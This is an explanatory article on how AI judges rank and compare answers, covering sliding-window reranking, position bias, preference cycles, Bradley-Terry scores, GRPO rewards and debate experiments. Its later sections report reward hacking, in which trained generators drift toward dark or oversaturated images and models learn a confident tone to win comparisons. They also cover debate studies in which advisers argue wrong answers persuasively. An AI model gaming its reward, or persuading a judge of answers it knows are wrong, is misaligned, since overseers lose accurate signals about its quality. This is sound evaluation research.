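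RankGPT, a listwise method from 2023, uses a sliding window to rank lists that are too long for one call. Given 100 passages, the model first orders the bottom 20. The window then moves up ten places, so the model ranks the best ten of those 20 together with the next ten passages. The ninth call ranks the top 20.

A smaller example shows how this affects the order. Suppose eight answers, numbered from 1 (best) to 8 (worst), start in the order 5, 3, 8, 2, 6, 1, 7, 4. The window holds four answers and moves up two places at a time, and the judge never makes a mistake.

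1. The judge orders the last four, and the list becomes 5, 3, 8, 2, **1, 4, 6, 7**.
2. It orders the middle four, and the list becomes 5, 3, **1, 2, 4, 8**, 6, 7.
3. It orders the first four, and the list becomes **1, 2, 3, 5**, 4, 8, 6, 7.

The two best answers always reach the top, because each window passes its best two upward. The rest of the ranking can still contain errors. Here, 5 ends up above 4, and 8 ends up above 6.

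The nine calls for 100 passages have to run one after another because each window depends on the result of the previous one. *Deal With It* (Clavié, Shandilya and colleagues, 2026) instead deals the passages into five groups, with the first passage going to group one, the second to group two, and so on. The model orders all five groups at the same time, and the best four from each group go into a final call. This takes six calls, but the user only waits for two rounds.

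In the example, dealing the eight answers into two groups of four puts 5, 8, 6 and 7 in one group and 3, 2, 1 and 4 in the other. If the best two of each group advance, the final call orders 1, 2, 5 and 6. The top two are right again, but 3 and 4 drop out because they were in the stronger group.

| Method | Calls for 8 candidates | Calls for 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scoring | 8 | 100 |
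| Every pair in both orders | 56 | 9,900 |
| Picking the best and worst of all that remain | 4 | 50 |
| Sliding window (4 or 20 at a time) | 3 | 9 |
| Dealt groups (4 or 20 at a time) | 3 | 6 |
| One list | 1 | 1 |

Dealing the passages out across groups matters when the retrieval system has already ranked them fairly well. If the groups were consecutive blocks, most of the best passages would be in the first block, and only four of them could advance. Clavié and colleagues tested this with Gemini 3 Flash on ten sets of search questions, using a score from 0 to 100 that rewards placing relevant passages near the top. Dealt groups scored 57.6, random groups 57.4 and consecutive blocks 54.9. AI answers usually come without a starting order, so random groups are the more relevant option for a judge.

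### How do current models handle long lists?

With current models, the choice between a sliding window and dealt groups mainly affects speed. Across six recent models, including Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.2, the two methods differed by an average of 0.09 points. In a timing test on 100 passages, the sliding window took 10.6 seconds and dealt groups took 2.9.

It is less clear how well current models can order 100 passages in a single call. Clavié and colleagues say models can't reliably order hundreds of documents this way, partly because their performance falls as the text gets longer. But they ran the models with reasoning switched off, and their main comparison doesn't include a call with all 100 passages. In that comparison, a single call with only the top 20 scored 53.8, so leaving out the other 80 lowered the score by about four points.

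Picking from a long list may be easier for a model than ordering it. In *More Efficient LLM Reranking with Whole-Pool, Setwise, Long-Context Language Models* (2026), nine open models ranked 100 passages with the whole pool in view, filling the ranking from both ends. This took 50 comparisons, 59% fewer than an earlier setwise method needed to rank only the top ten while comparing a few passages at a time.

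A list can still be too long for a model to accept. *A Comparative Reproducibility Study of Jev and Leading Reranking Models* (2026) reports that one hundred passages often exceed Jev's limit of 64,000 tokens, so it uses a sliding window of 50. Another option, described in *SumRank* (2026), is to summarize each document before ranking. That would be risky for a judge because the summary might omit the error that should decide the verdict.

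Search results are also easier to tell apart than several good answers to the same question, so these findings may not carry over to judging. The closest evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who had GPT-4o rank the six MT-Bench answers to each question in one call. It put 86.8% of pairs in the right order, about the same as when it judged them two at a time, which takes 30 calls for six answers. When GPT-4o wrote a verdict on every pair before the list, accuracy fell to 83.7%. Asking for the list directly was the most accurate of their listwise methods, but it also had the most position bias.

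### Shuffling and merging

Trying every order of a list quickly becomes impractical, since six answers have 720 possible orders and ten have more than 3.6 million. Rotating the list takes far fewer calls. The evaluator moves the first answer to the end after each call, so that n calls put each of the n answers in every position once, and then averages each answer's ranks.

Suppose a judge ranks answers P, Q and R in three calls, with the order of presentation rotated each time. It returns P, Q, R in the first call, Q, P, R in the second and P, R, Q in the third. The average rank is 1.33 for P, 2 for Q and 2.67 for R, so the merged order is P, Q, R. However, rotation shows Q directly after P in two of the three calls and never directly before it. If the judge is harsher on an answer that follows a very good one, it may treat Q too harshly. Adding the reversed orders or shuffling at random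 avoids this.

*Who can we trust?* (2026) describes LLM-RankFusion, a 2024 method that merges rankings from several judge models to reduce order effects and contradictory comparisons. As with pairs, merging can't remove a preference that all the rankings share.

### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

A judge's pairwise verdicts can contradict one another even if swapping the order of the candidates changes none of them. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, its preferences form a cycle, and no ranking agrees with all three verdicts.

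A judge's pairwise verdicts can form a cycle even if the judge makes no mistakes. *TAME* (2026) gives an example with three criteria, on which A scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, B scores 0.3, 0.9 and 0.6, and C scores 0.6, 0.3 and 0.9. A judge that prefers whichever answer is better on more criteria will choose B over A (on the second and third), C over B (on the first and third) and A over C (on the first and second). These verdicts form a cycle among answers that are equally good overall, since all three have the same average score.

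Noise also produces cycles. If a judge decided each of the three comparisons by flipping a coin, two of the eight possible outcomes (25%) would be cycles. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) treats most cycles as noise and uses them to find unreliable verdicts, but acknowledges that some come from real conflicts between criteria. Repeating the comparisons removes the cycles caused by noise, but not those caused by conflicting criteria.

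Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured cycles on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of varied instructions. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) measured them on long answers to questions, and Tripathi and colleagues measured them on UltraFeedback, a public collection of model answers. Tripathi and colleagues counted a cycle whenever the judge preferred A to B and B to C but not A to C, so their figures may include some ties between A and C.

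| Judge | Material | Cycles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | AlpacaEval | 4.0% to 8.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | AlpacaEval | 20.9% to 22.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | UltraFeedback | 10.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | UltraFeedback | 7.6% |
| GPT-4o | Long answers | 4.7% |
| Llama 4 | Long answers | 12.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 | Long answers | 15.3% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate is close to what coin flips would give. In more than 96% of its cases, its preference on at least one pair changed with the order, so position probably decided many of its verdicts. GPT-4-Turbo had the most cycles when all three models were about equally good, which fits the remark in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) that cycles are common among near-equal alternatives.

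Many cycles disappear when position bias is removed. In the summary experiment by Zarei and colleagues, at most 1.7% of triples formed a cycle when all three verdicts stayed the same after the order was changed. But few triples met this condition, only 117 to 161 out of 800 in the worst cases. Xu and colleagues found that judging each pair in both orders instead of one random order reduced GPT-4-Turbo's cycles by 17% to 44%. Some cycles remained even where the order made no difference, so position bias isn't the only cause.

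Xu and colleagues also found that letting the judge declare ties increased both position bias and cycles. By contrast, Zarei and colleagues benefited from an "equal" option, but they used newer judges and combined the option with a separate assessment of each criterion. Evaluators who want to allow ties should therefore test the effect on their own judge.

### How a Bradley-Terry score hides a cycle

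Leaderboards often turn pairwise verdicts into scores with a Bradley-Terry model, which always produces a consistent ranking, even from contradictory verdicts. If θ_A and θ_B are the scores of A and B, the model predicts that A beats B with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B)).

The best-fitting scores are those for which each candidate's predicted number of wins equals its actual number.

Suppose a judge compares each pair 100 times, and A beats B 70 times, B beats C 70 times and C beats A 70 times. Each candidate wins 100 comparisons in total, 70 against one rival and 30 against the other. If all three have the same score, the model predicts 50 wins against each rival, which is also 100 in total. Equal scores are the best fit because they match these totals exactly.

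The fitted scores would be the same if every pair had split 50 to 50, so someone who sees only the scores can't tell three evenly matched candidates from three that beat one another in a circle. The pairwise results do show the difference, because two evenly matched candidates would produce a split at least as uneven as 70 to 30 less than once in 10,000 series of 100 independent comparisons. Publishing predicted and actual win rates for each pair would show where the scores conflict with the results.

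### How the baseline changes a ranking

AlpacaEval, like Arena-Hard, compares each model only with a fixed baseline, here GPT-4-Turbo. This shortcut works only if a model that does better against the baseline would also do better against the other models.

Xu and colleagues tested this by using each of 20 models as the baseline in turn, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Only 20% of the models had the same rank in all 20 rankings. On average, 61% of the models had the same rank in any two rankings.

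These changes came from inconsistencies smaller than a cycle between whole models. Xu and colleagues found no such cycles when they averaged over all the instructions and judged both orders. GPT-4-Turbo won 50% of its comparisons with GPT-4o, so a Bradley-Terry model would give them the same score and predict the same win rate against any third model. But against Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o won 68% and GPT-4-Turbo won 72%. GPT-4-Turbo therefore ties with GPT-4o when GPT-4o is the baseline, but ranks above it when the baseline is Claude 3 Opus.

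Such gaps are small, and noise in the win rates could also make closely matched models trade places. The 20% figure is also strict, because a model loses its place if even one neighbor overtakes it in one ranking. The results show that a single baseline isn't enough to determine the order of similar models, but they don't show that using one would put a weak model above a strong one.

Comparing every pair of models and fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the results removes the dependence on one baseline. With a correction for answer length, this raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's human votes from 95.0% to 96.4%. However, 20 models then require 190 pairings, instead of 19 with a single baseline. Xu and colleagues match each new model mainly with opponents of similar strength, so adding one to a leaderboard of 20 takes about five pairings and gives nearly the same ranking.

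### Changing the third candidate

A single ranked list can't contain a cycle, because it puts every candidate in one order. But a judge can still be inconsistent across lists. It has choice-set sensitivity if it ranks A above B when the third candidate is C, but B above A when the third candidate is D.

Tripathi and colleagues measured the effect of a third candidate with two Llama 3 models on UltraFeedback. They kept answers A and B in the same positions and changed only the third answer.

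| Judge | Reversals with the third answer last | Reversals with the third answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 10.5% | 17.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.1% | 13.5% |

The third answer had more influence when the judge read it before A and B. This resembles the batch experiments, in which earlier answers and verdicts affected later ones. Asking the judge only about instruction following lowered the rates slightly, to between 6.0% and 14.6%.

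Some of the reversals may have little to do with what the third answer says. If A and B are almost equally good, any change to the prompt might reverse their ranking. Rewording C would show how often this happens, but Tripathi and colleagues don't report such a test. Both judges are also from 2024, and newer models may reverse less often, just as they are less affected by position.

A reversal can also happen because D exposes a real error in A, as the worked answer of 96 exposed the error in 144 in the cube example. In that case, the list with C gave the wrong order. As with a position flip, if one answer really is better, one of the two verdicts must be wrong, but the reversal alone doesn't show which.

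### Consistent scores can still be wrong

Once a judge has scored each answer separately, the scores can't form a cycle, and a new candidate doesn't change them. *TAME* uses this to stop a system that repeatedly revises its own work from cycling through the same versions. If the system accepts a revision only when its score is strictly higher, it can never return to an earlier version, whereas with a pairwise judge it could move from A to B to C and back to A.

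Turning scores into verdicts can bring back a milder inconsistency. Suppose an evaluator counts any difference below one point as a tie, and answers A, B and C score 7.0, 6.4 and 5.8. A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C. Xu and colleagues warn that such conversions may create contradictions, depending on how fine the scale is and how consistently the judge applies it.

A consistent judge can still be inaccurate. A judge that gave one point per word would never produce a cycle, and no third answer could change its ranking, but it would reward padding. The separate scores that put Alpaca-13B above GPT-4 in Tripathi and colleagues' leaderboard test were also consistent. Averaging over criteria can also hide a conflict, as a Bradley-Terry fit does. The three answers in the *TAME* example all average 0.6, although they have very different strengths, and a user who cares most about the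 first criterion should choose A.

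## How the format shapes the reward in training

In training, unlike on a leaderboard, the judge's scores change the model. It learns to produce whatever the judge rewards, including answers the judge rewards by mistake. Which mistakes the judge makes depends partly on how many answers it sees at once. A reward model trained on pairs may still score each answer separately.

### Learning from pairs, reading one answer at a time

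A classic reward model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, each with a label for the better one. If A is the better answer, the Bradley-Terry loss for the pair is

log(1 + e^−(s(x, A) − s(x, B))).

The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to A winning. Training adjusts the model to lower this loss. It is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.31 when A leads by one point, 0.05 when A leads by three, and 1.31 when B leads by one.

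The model scores A and B in separate passes, and only this formula combines the two scores. After training, it scores one answer at a time, so it meets the independence condition even though it learned only from pairs. It can still pick up bias from the labels. If the people who labelled the pairs tended to favour a confident tone, the model will probably learn to score confident answers higher.

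The loss depends only on the difference between the scores. Adding five points to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so an answer that scores 2 on one prompt may be as good as an answer that scores 4 on another. Developers who want a fixed pass mark have to set the scale some other way.

A joint reward model takes in both answers before it produces anything. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *ReinDriveGen*, built one model of each kind for a system that edits driving videos, for example to make a car spin on the spot. Both models judge close-ups of the generated cars, and both start from the same image features. The separate model turns each close-up into a score from 0 to 1 and learns through the Bradley-Terry loss. The joint model feeds the features of both close-ups into one small network, h, once in each order. The probability that A is better is then

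1 / (1 + e^−d), where d = (h(A, B) − h(B, A)) / 2.

Swapping the images only changes the sign of d, so the model picks the same image in either order and has no position bias. It can still produce cycles, because the formula doesn't require its verdict on A and B to be consistent with its verdicts on other pairs.

Zhang and colleagues created pairs with a known better image by giving the video generator less guidance for one of the two. On test pairs, the joint model was right 95% of the time and the separate model 91%. The separate model may have been at a disadvantage, though. Its scores can differ by at most 1, so it can't give any preference a probability above 73%. The loss therefore keeps pushing it to score every better image 1 and every worse one 0, even though images of middling quality are better in some pairs and worse in others.

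Even without such limits, the Bradley-Terry loss always favours a wider gap. *Think Before You Score* reports that when a judge scoring one image at a time was trained with a reward that grew with the gap between the preferred image and the other one, its scores drifted to the two ends of the scale. The remedy was to give no extra reward for a gap beyond a set margin. The judge scores each image eight times without seeing the other, and a score earns a reward of 1 if it falls on the correct side of the other image's average by more than the margin. If the other image averages 0.60 and the margin is 0.05, scores of 0.70 and 0.95 for the better image earn the same reward. Without such a limit, a judge may give eight good images almost the same top score, making it hard to tell which is best.

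### When does it help to learn from differences?

When the training data contain a score for every answer, a developer can train a scorer to fit those scores directly or to fit the differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analyses this choice mathematically. Both methods produce a scorer that reads one answer at a time, so the results concern the choice of training loss, not whether a judge should see candidates together or separately.

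The main condition is that an answer's true reward consists of a part the scorer can learn and a shift that depends only on the prompt. Such a shift arises, for example, when a rater marks all answers to hard questions more strictly. Each prompt also needs at least two scored answers.

| Answer | Length (hundreds of words) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Easy prompt, first answer | 3 | 9 |
| Easy prompt, second answer | 4 | 8 |
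| Hard prompt, first answer | 1 | 4 |
| Hard prompt, second answer | 2 | 3 |

For both prompts, the shorter answer is better by one point. But a straight line fitted to all four scores rises by 1.8 points for every extra hundred words, because the easy prompt has higher scores and also happens to have longer answers. A scorer that learned this line would choose the worse answer for both prompts. Fitting the score differences within each prompt gives the correct slope of −1, because subtracting one score from the other removes the effect of the prompt's difficulty.

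Lee and colleagues prove that this holds more generally when the scorer comes from a finite list of possible scorers. In that case, the guarantee for fitting differences no longer includes the error caused by the shift, but the guarantee for direct fitting still does. They also construct a case where fitting differences almost always finds the best answers, while direct fitting keeps choosing badly no matter how many prompts are used.

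For linear scorers, which add up weighted features of an answer, neither method is always better. Subtracting scores removes the shift but also discards information. If nearly all the answers to a prompt are alike in the respect that matters, few of their differences are informative, and a scorer can learn more by comparing scores across prompts. In a simulation without any shift, direct fitting did better in every case with at least some variation of this kind. When Lee and colleagues made the shift large enough, fitting differences did better.

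Lee and colleagues then tested linear scorers on real answers from a language model, using scores from three existing reward models, with 800 prompts for training and 200 for testing. Fitting differences was clearly better for all three once each prompt had at least 64 scored answers. With 512, it reduced the shortfall from the best possible choice by 10% to 24%. An ordinary preference pair has only two answers. The proofs are also limited to squared differences and don't cover the Bradley-Terry loss, and the researchers leave open whether real rewards have the two-part form that the proofs assume.

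### Rewards relative to a group

A shift that affects every answer to a prompt also does no harm in the most common way of using these scores. Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, gives each rollout for a prompt an advantage,

(reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training makes rollouts with positive advantages more likely. A strict judge that takes two points off every rollout's score also lowers the average by two points, so the advantages stay the same.

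Unfortunately, dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the score differences. Suppose seven of eight rollouts score 7 and one scores 8. The average is 7.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the seven get advantages of about −0.38 and the eighth gets about +2.65. If the eighth had scored 10 instead, the advantages would be the same. A one-point difference, which may only be noise in the judge's score, affects training as much as a three-point difference. If all eight score 7, the model learns nothing from the prompt about which rollout to prefer.

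*Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls this an "illusory advantage" and proposes comparing every pair of rollouts and using each one's win rate as its reward. A rollout that wins six of its seven comparisons gets 6/7. The paper argues that win rates spread out between 0 and 1, whereas separate scores for similar images are often very close.

A wider spread can't be the whole explanation, though, because GRPO divides by the spread. The table shows the advantages for several sets of eight rewards.

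| Rewards | Lowest advantage | Highest advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Seven scores of 7 and one of 8 | −0.38 | +2.65 |
| Scores from 3.10 to 3.17 in equal steps | −1.53 | +1.53 |
| Scores from 3.10 to 3.16 in equal steps, and one of 3.40 | −0.70 | +2.59 |
| Win rates from 0/7 to 7/7 in equal steps | −1.53 | +1.53 |

Converting scores to win rates limits the influence of an unusually high score, like the one in the third row, because the best rollout can't do better than win every comparison. It doesn't stop tiny differences from driving the training, since win rates give the same advantages as equally spaced scores, even if those scores cover a range of only 0.07. In the first row, the conversion would change nothing, because the seven equal scores would become seven equal win rates.

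### What a win rate leaves out

A win rate measures how an answer compares with the rest of its group, not how good the group is. The same answer can win six of seven comparisons in a weak group and one of seven in a strong one. Its reward then falls from 0.86 to 0.14, and if the rollouts in each group have a clear order, its advantage falls from +1.09 to −1.09.

Separate scores lead to a similar reversal once GRPO subtracts the group's average. An answer that scores 7 is above average if the others score 5, but below average if they score 8. The developer can still see the original 7, though. With win rates, every comparison gives one win and one loss, so the group's average is always 0.5, and a graph of the average reward would stay flat even if the model improved enormously.

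Zhang and colleagues had this problem because they also trained their video generator on win rates, which they note are not comparable between groups. So every five training steps, they had the joint reward model compare a video from the current model with one from the original model. The current model's result rose steadily. This shows that training produced videos the reward model rates higher, but it isn't independent evidence that the videos got better, because the same reward model supplied the training signal.

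### How many judge calls each format needs

When comparing every pair of rollouts would take too many calls, one option is to choose a rollout at random as a pivot and compare the others only with it.

| Format | Calls for n rollouts | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scoring | n | 8 | 16 |
| Pivot, both orders | 2(n − 1) | 14 | 30 |
| All pairs, one order | n(n − 1)/2 | 28 | 120 |
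| All pairs, both orders | n(n − 1) | 56 | 240 |
| All triplets, one order | n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 | 56 | 560 |

These figures are for a single prompt. A training step with 32 prompts and eight rollouts each would take 256 calls if the judge scores each rollout separately and 1,792 if it compares every pair in both orders.

Comparing all pairs can add only modest time if the calls run in parallel. Wang, Li and colleagues timed the rewards for four groups of images per step, using four processors to run the reward models. With eight images in each group, separate scoring took 3 seconds and comparing all pairs took 7. With 16, they took 5 and 22 seconds. The comparisons numbered 112 and 480, which means that the reward model judged each pair only once, so its position bias would not have cancelled within a pair.

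A joint model can also be designed to need much less computation. In the model that Zhang and colleagues built, a large network extracts features from one image at a time, so it processes only 16 close-ups to prepare all 120 comparisons. Only the small network at the end runs for each pair. A language model that reads two answers in one prompt can't easily divide its work this way.

### Four ways to reward the same model

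Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, compared four of these formats in training. The team, mostly from Meta's research lab FAIR, trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The model wrote eight rollouts per prompt, and another copy of Qwen3-1.7B judged them. In the joint formats, the judge scored every answer it saw from 0 to 10, and each rollout's reward was the average of the scores it received.

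They tested the trained models on AlpacaEval and on the hard prompts and creative writing tasks in a newer version of Arena-Hard. The first column shows the AlpacaEval win rate corrected for answer length, and the second shows the uncorrected rate. Brackets show the intervals reported for Arena-Hard.

| Reward during training | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
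|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 37.5% | 39.2% | 6.4% (5.8–7.1) | 6.9% (5.9–8.0) |
| Separate | 40.1% | 46.2% | 5.3% (4.6–6.1) | 12.4% (10.8–13.8) |
| Pivot | 41.0% | 42.8% | 6.3% (5.5–7.1) | 13.9% (12.6–15.1) |
| All pairs | 43.9% | 49.2% | 8.5% (7.7–9.3) | 14.7% (13.3–16.5) |
| Triplets | 42.0% | 48.1% | 10.1% (9.2–11.1) | 13.1% (11.7–14.9) |

On the hard prompts, the all-pairs and triplet rewards did clearly better than separate scoring, which left the model no better than before training. The intervals for all pairs and triplets barely overlap. On creative writing, every kind of reward roughly doubled the win rate, and all four intervals overlap. Triplets did worse than pairs on AlpacaEval, so showing the judge more answers at once didn't help everywhere.

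It's hard to say how much of the improvement came from seeing answers together, because the judge also scored each rollout many more times in the better formats. Separate scoring gave each rollout one score, comparing all pairs in both orders gave it 14, and triplets gave it at least 21. If the errors in 14 scores were independent, averaging them would reduce the noise to about 27% of a single score's. It would also break many of the ties that single scores leave. A fairer test would have included a model trained on the average of seven separate scores per rollout, which takes the same 56 calls as the pairwise comparisons.

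The pivot format comes closest to separating the two explanations. It takes 14 calls, compared with eight for separate scoring, and gives most rollouts two scores instead of one. The judge still sees two answers together, but the trained model did only slightly better than with separate scoring on the length-controlled and hard-prompt measures, and worse on raw AlpacaEval. This suggests much of the gain from comparing all pairs came from averaging. However, the pivot is chosen at random, and a bad answer is a poor reference point for telling good ones apart.

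The choice of judge also limits what the experiment shows. A judge with 1.7 billion parameters gives noisy scores, so averaging can help it more than it would help a stronger judge. The final evaluation used stronger judges, GPT-4o for AlpacaEval and GPT-4.1 for Arena-Hard, but they compared each answer with one from a fixed baseline. A model that had learned to look good in comparisons would therefore have done well in these tests too.

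Correcting for length lowers the win rate by 6.1 points for the model trained on separate scores, 5.3 for the one trained on all pairs, and 1.7 for the untrained model. Both kinds of training therefore probably encouraged longer answers, but the results don't suggest that comparison made the model rely more on length than separate scoring did.

A better separate scorer can close part of the gap. Aggarwal and colleagues also trained the same model with Skywork-Reward-V2, a classic eight-billion-parameter reward model. The trained model reached 43.0% on length-controlled AlpacaEval, close to the 43.9% from all pairs, but did worse on the hard prompts, at 6.0%, and on creative writing, at 8.4%. Training with Athene-RM, another classic reward model of the same size, gave the best result on creative writing, 15.8%, but the worst on the hard prompts, 4.3%.

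For mathematics, where an answer is either right or wrong, Aggarwal and colleagues chose separate scoring. Training with a 32-billion-parameter judge that reasons before scoring raised the model's average on five sets of competition problems from 35.2% to 43.4%, while training with Skywork-Reward-V2 raised it only to 36.0%. Both judges read one answer at a time, so this gap reflects the quality of the judge, and it is larger than the gap between formats on AlpacaEval. Skywork-Reward-V2 was the best public reward model on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time, so accuracy on a fixed set of answers is an unreliable guide to how well a judge will train a model.

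### Do win rates prevent reward hacking?

In reward hacking, the reward keeps rising while the outputs get worse. Wang, Li and colleagues give two examples from training FLUX.1-dev, an open image generator, on separate scores. With one reward model, the images drifted toward an unnaturally dark style. With another, HPSv2, the colours became far too saturated, and the quality collapsed after about 160 steps. Neither change appeared when the reward was a win rate from a joint reward model.

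That comparison changes the judge as well as the reward, so they added a third version. It takes the separate scores from UnifiedReward, the model that had led to the dark images, and counts the higher score in each pair as a win. The reward is then a win rate, but the judge never sees two images together. The first column of results below comes from UniGenBench, a set of 600 prompts with specific points to check. The second comes from GenEval, an older test of whether the right objects appear in an image.

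| Reward during training | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 61.3 | 62.9 |
| Separate scores | 63.6 | 67.3 |
| Win rates from separate scores | 64.3 | 68.1 |
| Win rates from joint comparisons | 69.5 | 70.5 |

Joint comparisons beat separate scores by 5.8 points on UniGenBench. Converting the separate scores into win rates accounts for only 0.7 of those points, and the rest came with the change to the joint judge. The largest gains were in rendering text, from 34.4 to 47.1, and in logical reasoning, from 32.1 to 44.1. These results are more convincing than a test based on comparisons, because Gemini 2.5 Pro answered yes-or-no questions about each image separately. Its answers matched the majority of five human annotators in 83% of 400 sampled checks. However, the joint judge, UnifiedReward-Think, is a different model from the separate scorer and may simply be better.

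For reward hacking, by contrast, Wang, Li and colleagues report that converting the separate scores into win rates alone substantially reduced the dark drift. If so, the protection comes mainly from ignoring how far one image outscores another, and a developer can get it without showing the judge two images at once. However, the evidence is a set of example images, with no count of how often the problem occurred.

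Converting scores to win rates can't remove a consistent bias. If a darker image always scores slightly higher than an equally good lighter one, it also wins every comparison between them. The conversion only keeps an unusually dark image from earning extra reward for being much darker than the next darkest. That may slow the drift, but training still pushes the images to become darker.

Wang, Li and colleagues also tested the effect of random mistakes by reversing 10% of the joint judge's verdicts during training. The UniGenBench result fell only from 69.5 to 67.9. Random reversals pull all win rates toward one half, so an expected win rate of 0.9 becomes 0.82 and one of 0.1 becomes 0.18, but the expected order stays the same. A judge that prefers dark images, or a distractor feature such as a confident tone, favours the same kind of answer each time, so its mistakes do not average out.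 The test therefore provides little evidence about reward hacking, which depends on consistent mistakes.

### Learning to win comparisons

Tripathi and colleagues found that a change of style flips pairwise verdicts far more often than separate scores, which suggests how pairwise rewards could create their own hacking problem. Their tests used another model to add the style on purpose, but a model in training produces many variations by itself, and the ones that win become more common.

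Suppose eight rollouts are equally good, but four have a more confident tone. If a judge scores each one separately and gives them all a 7, every rollout has zero advantage. A pairwise judge that always prefers the confident tone, and otherwise chooses at random, gives the confident rollouts an average win rate of 5.5/7, or 0.79, and the others 1.5/7, or 0.21. From this prompt, the model then learns only to sound more confident. Even if the judge preferred the confident answer in only 60% of these mixed pairs, the average win rates would be 0.56 and 0.44, and the effect could build up over many prompts.

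The problem may grow during training. Early on, some rollouts are much better than others, so a judge's modest preference for style rarely decides their order. As the model improves, its rollouts may become more alike in quality, and style would then decide more of the comparisons. Separate scores have the same problem if they are fine enough to reflect style, as the dark and oversaturated images show. Coarser scores are less affected by style, but they also miss small improvements in quality.

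One remedy is to count only clear wins. Zhang and colleagues give a close-up a win only if the joint model is more than 85% sure that it is better, so many near-ties produce no winner. This would help with the judge's 60% preference for a confident tone if its reported confidence were accurate, but not if the tone made the judge very confident. Another is to add a reward with different weaknesses. Wang, Li and colleagues combined win rates with a separate score for how well the image matches the prompt. This raised the UniGenBench result slightly, to 70.0, and slightly lowered several measures of image quality, with no obvious reward hacking.

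### Opposite choices for images and video

Two 2026 papers on visual generation considered the same problems but chose different formats. Zhang and colleagues used joint comparison for their driving videos. For each edited scene, the generator produces 16 videos, and the joint model compares the same car in the same frame across all of them. A video's reward is its average win rate, with larger cars counting for more. Comparison suits this task well because the videos are nearly identical except for the quality of the car.

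Zhang and colleagues also trained the generator on the scores of their separate model, for 200 steps on each of five kinds of edit. They report that the separate scores brought limited improvement and sometimes led to visible artefacts, while the joint comparisons gave more realistic cars. They support this with a selection of images, so the size of the difference is unclear. The only figures for the two formats are the 95% and 91% accuracies, which come from pairs that they degraded on purpose, not from images the generator produced while being trained for a higher reward.

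*Think Before You Score* instead uses a judge that sees one image, lists what matters for that prompt, checks each item and then gives a score. It uses pairs only to train the judge, in the last stage of that training. That stage raised the judge's accuracy on two sets of image pairs from 70.1% to 71.2% and from 65.8% to 67.9%, so most of its ability came from the earlier training on written assessments and scores.

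Its separate scores then improved three image generators on every test reported. One was FLUX.1-dev, which Wang, Li and colleagues also used. Its GenEval score rose from 66 to 73 with the newer separate scorer. In the experiments by Wang, Li and colleagues, it rose from 62.9 to 70.5 with joint comparisons and to 67.3 with the older separate scorer. The starting points and training settings differ, so this rough comparison can't show which method is better, but it suggests that a good separate scorer can improve a generator about as much as joint comparison can.

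The two approaches also used their judge calls differently. For FLUX.1-dev, training with the separate scorer used 24 images per prompt and scored each one, which takes 24 calls. Wang, Li and colleagues generated eight and compared every pair once, which takes 28. It may be better to score more answers than to compare a few thoroughly when generating an answer takes little compute and judging it takes a lot. When each answer takes a lot of compute to generate, as with a long video, the extra comparisons add relatively little to the total.

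## What debate experiments show about hearing both sides

In a debate, each model tries to show the judge what is wrong with the other's case, whereas ordinary answers affect the verdicts on each other only as a side effect of being compared. Some debate experiments test, more directly than most work on AI judges, whether a judge does better when it reads two texts together.

### How debate and consultancy work

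A typical experiment starts with a question and two answers, one right and one wrong. Each debater has to defend the answer it receives, even if it would have chosen the other. The debaters need to know something the judge doesn't, so many experiments use questions about a short story that only the debaters can read. They can quote from the story, and a program marks genuine quotations. The judge can rely on those but can't check anything else the debaters say about the story.

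Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, give an example in which two debaters disagree about why a family in a science-fiction story is travelling together. One says the family wants to colonize new planets, and quotes a character who expects to have "a good-sized community" in time. The other says the family wants to make money, and objects that the quotation is only about having children. The judge knows the quotation is genuine, but has to decide which reading is right without seeing the rest of the story.

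The usual baseline for debate is consultancy, in which a single adviser has to argue for the wrong answer half the time. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced this baseline as a worst case of training on human feedback, in which a model learns to sound right whether or not it is. Debate should do better if lies are harder to defend than to refute.

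### The first comparisons

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, mostly student debaters, to argue and to judge. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, in which a single adviser argues unopposed. In about half of the mistakes after consultancies, the adviser had withheld relevant evidence that an opponent could have supplied. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers, judges did equally well in both formats.

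Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used stronger AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Human judges were right 88% of the time after debates and 78% after consultancies, while AI judges were right 76% and 54% of the time. The judge's accuracy rose with more persuasive debaters and fell with more persuasive consultants.

The AI judges probably did so badly in consultancy because they tended to agree with whoever was speaking. Arnesen and colleagues note that the judge in this experiment sided with the strongest advisers more than 90% of the time. If half the advisers are wrong, a judge that agrees with 90% of them can be right at most 60% of the time, because even if it believes every honest adviser, it must also believe 80% of the dishonest ones. A judge in a debate can't agree with both sides, so it avoids this problem even if neither debater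 says anything useful about the other's case.

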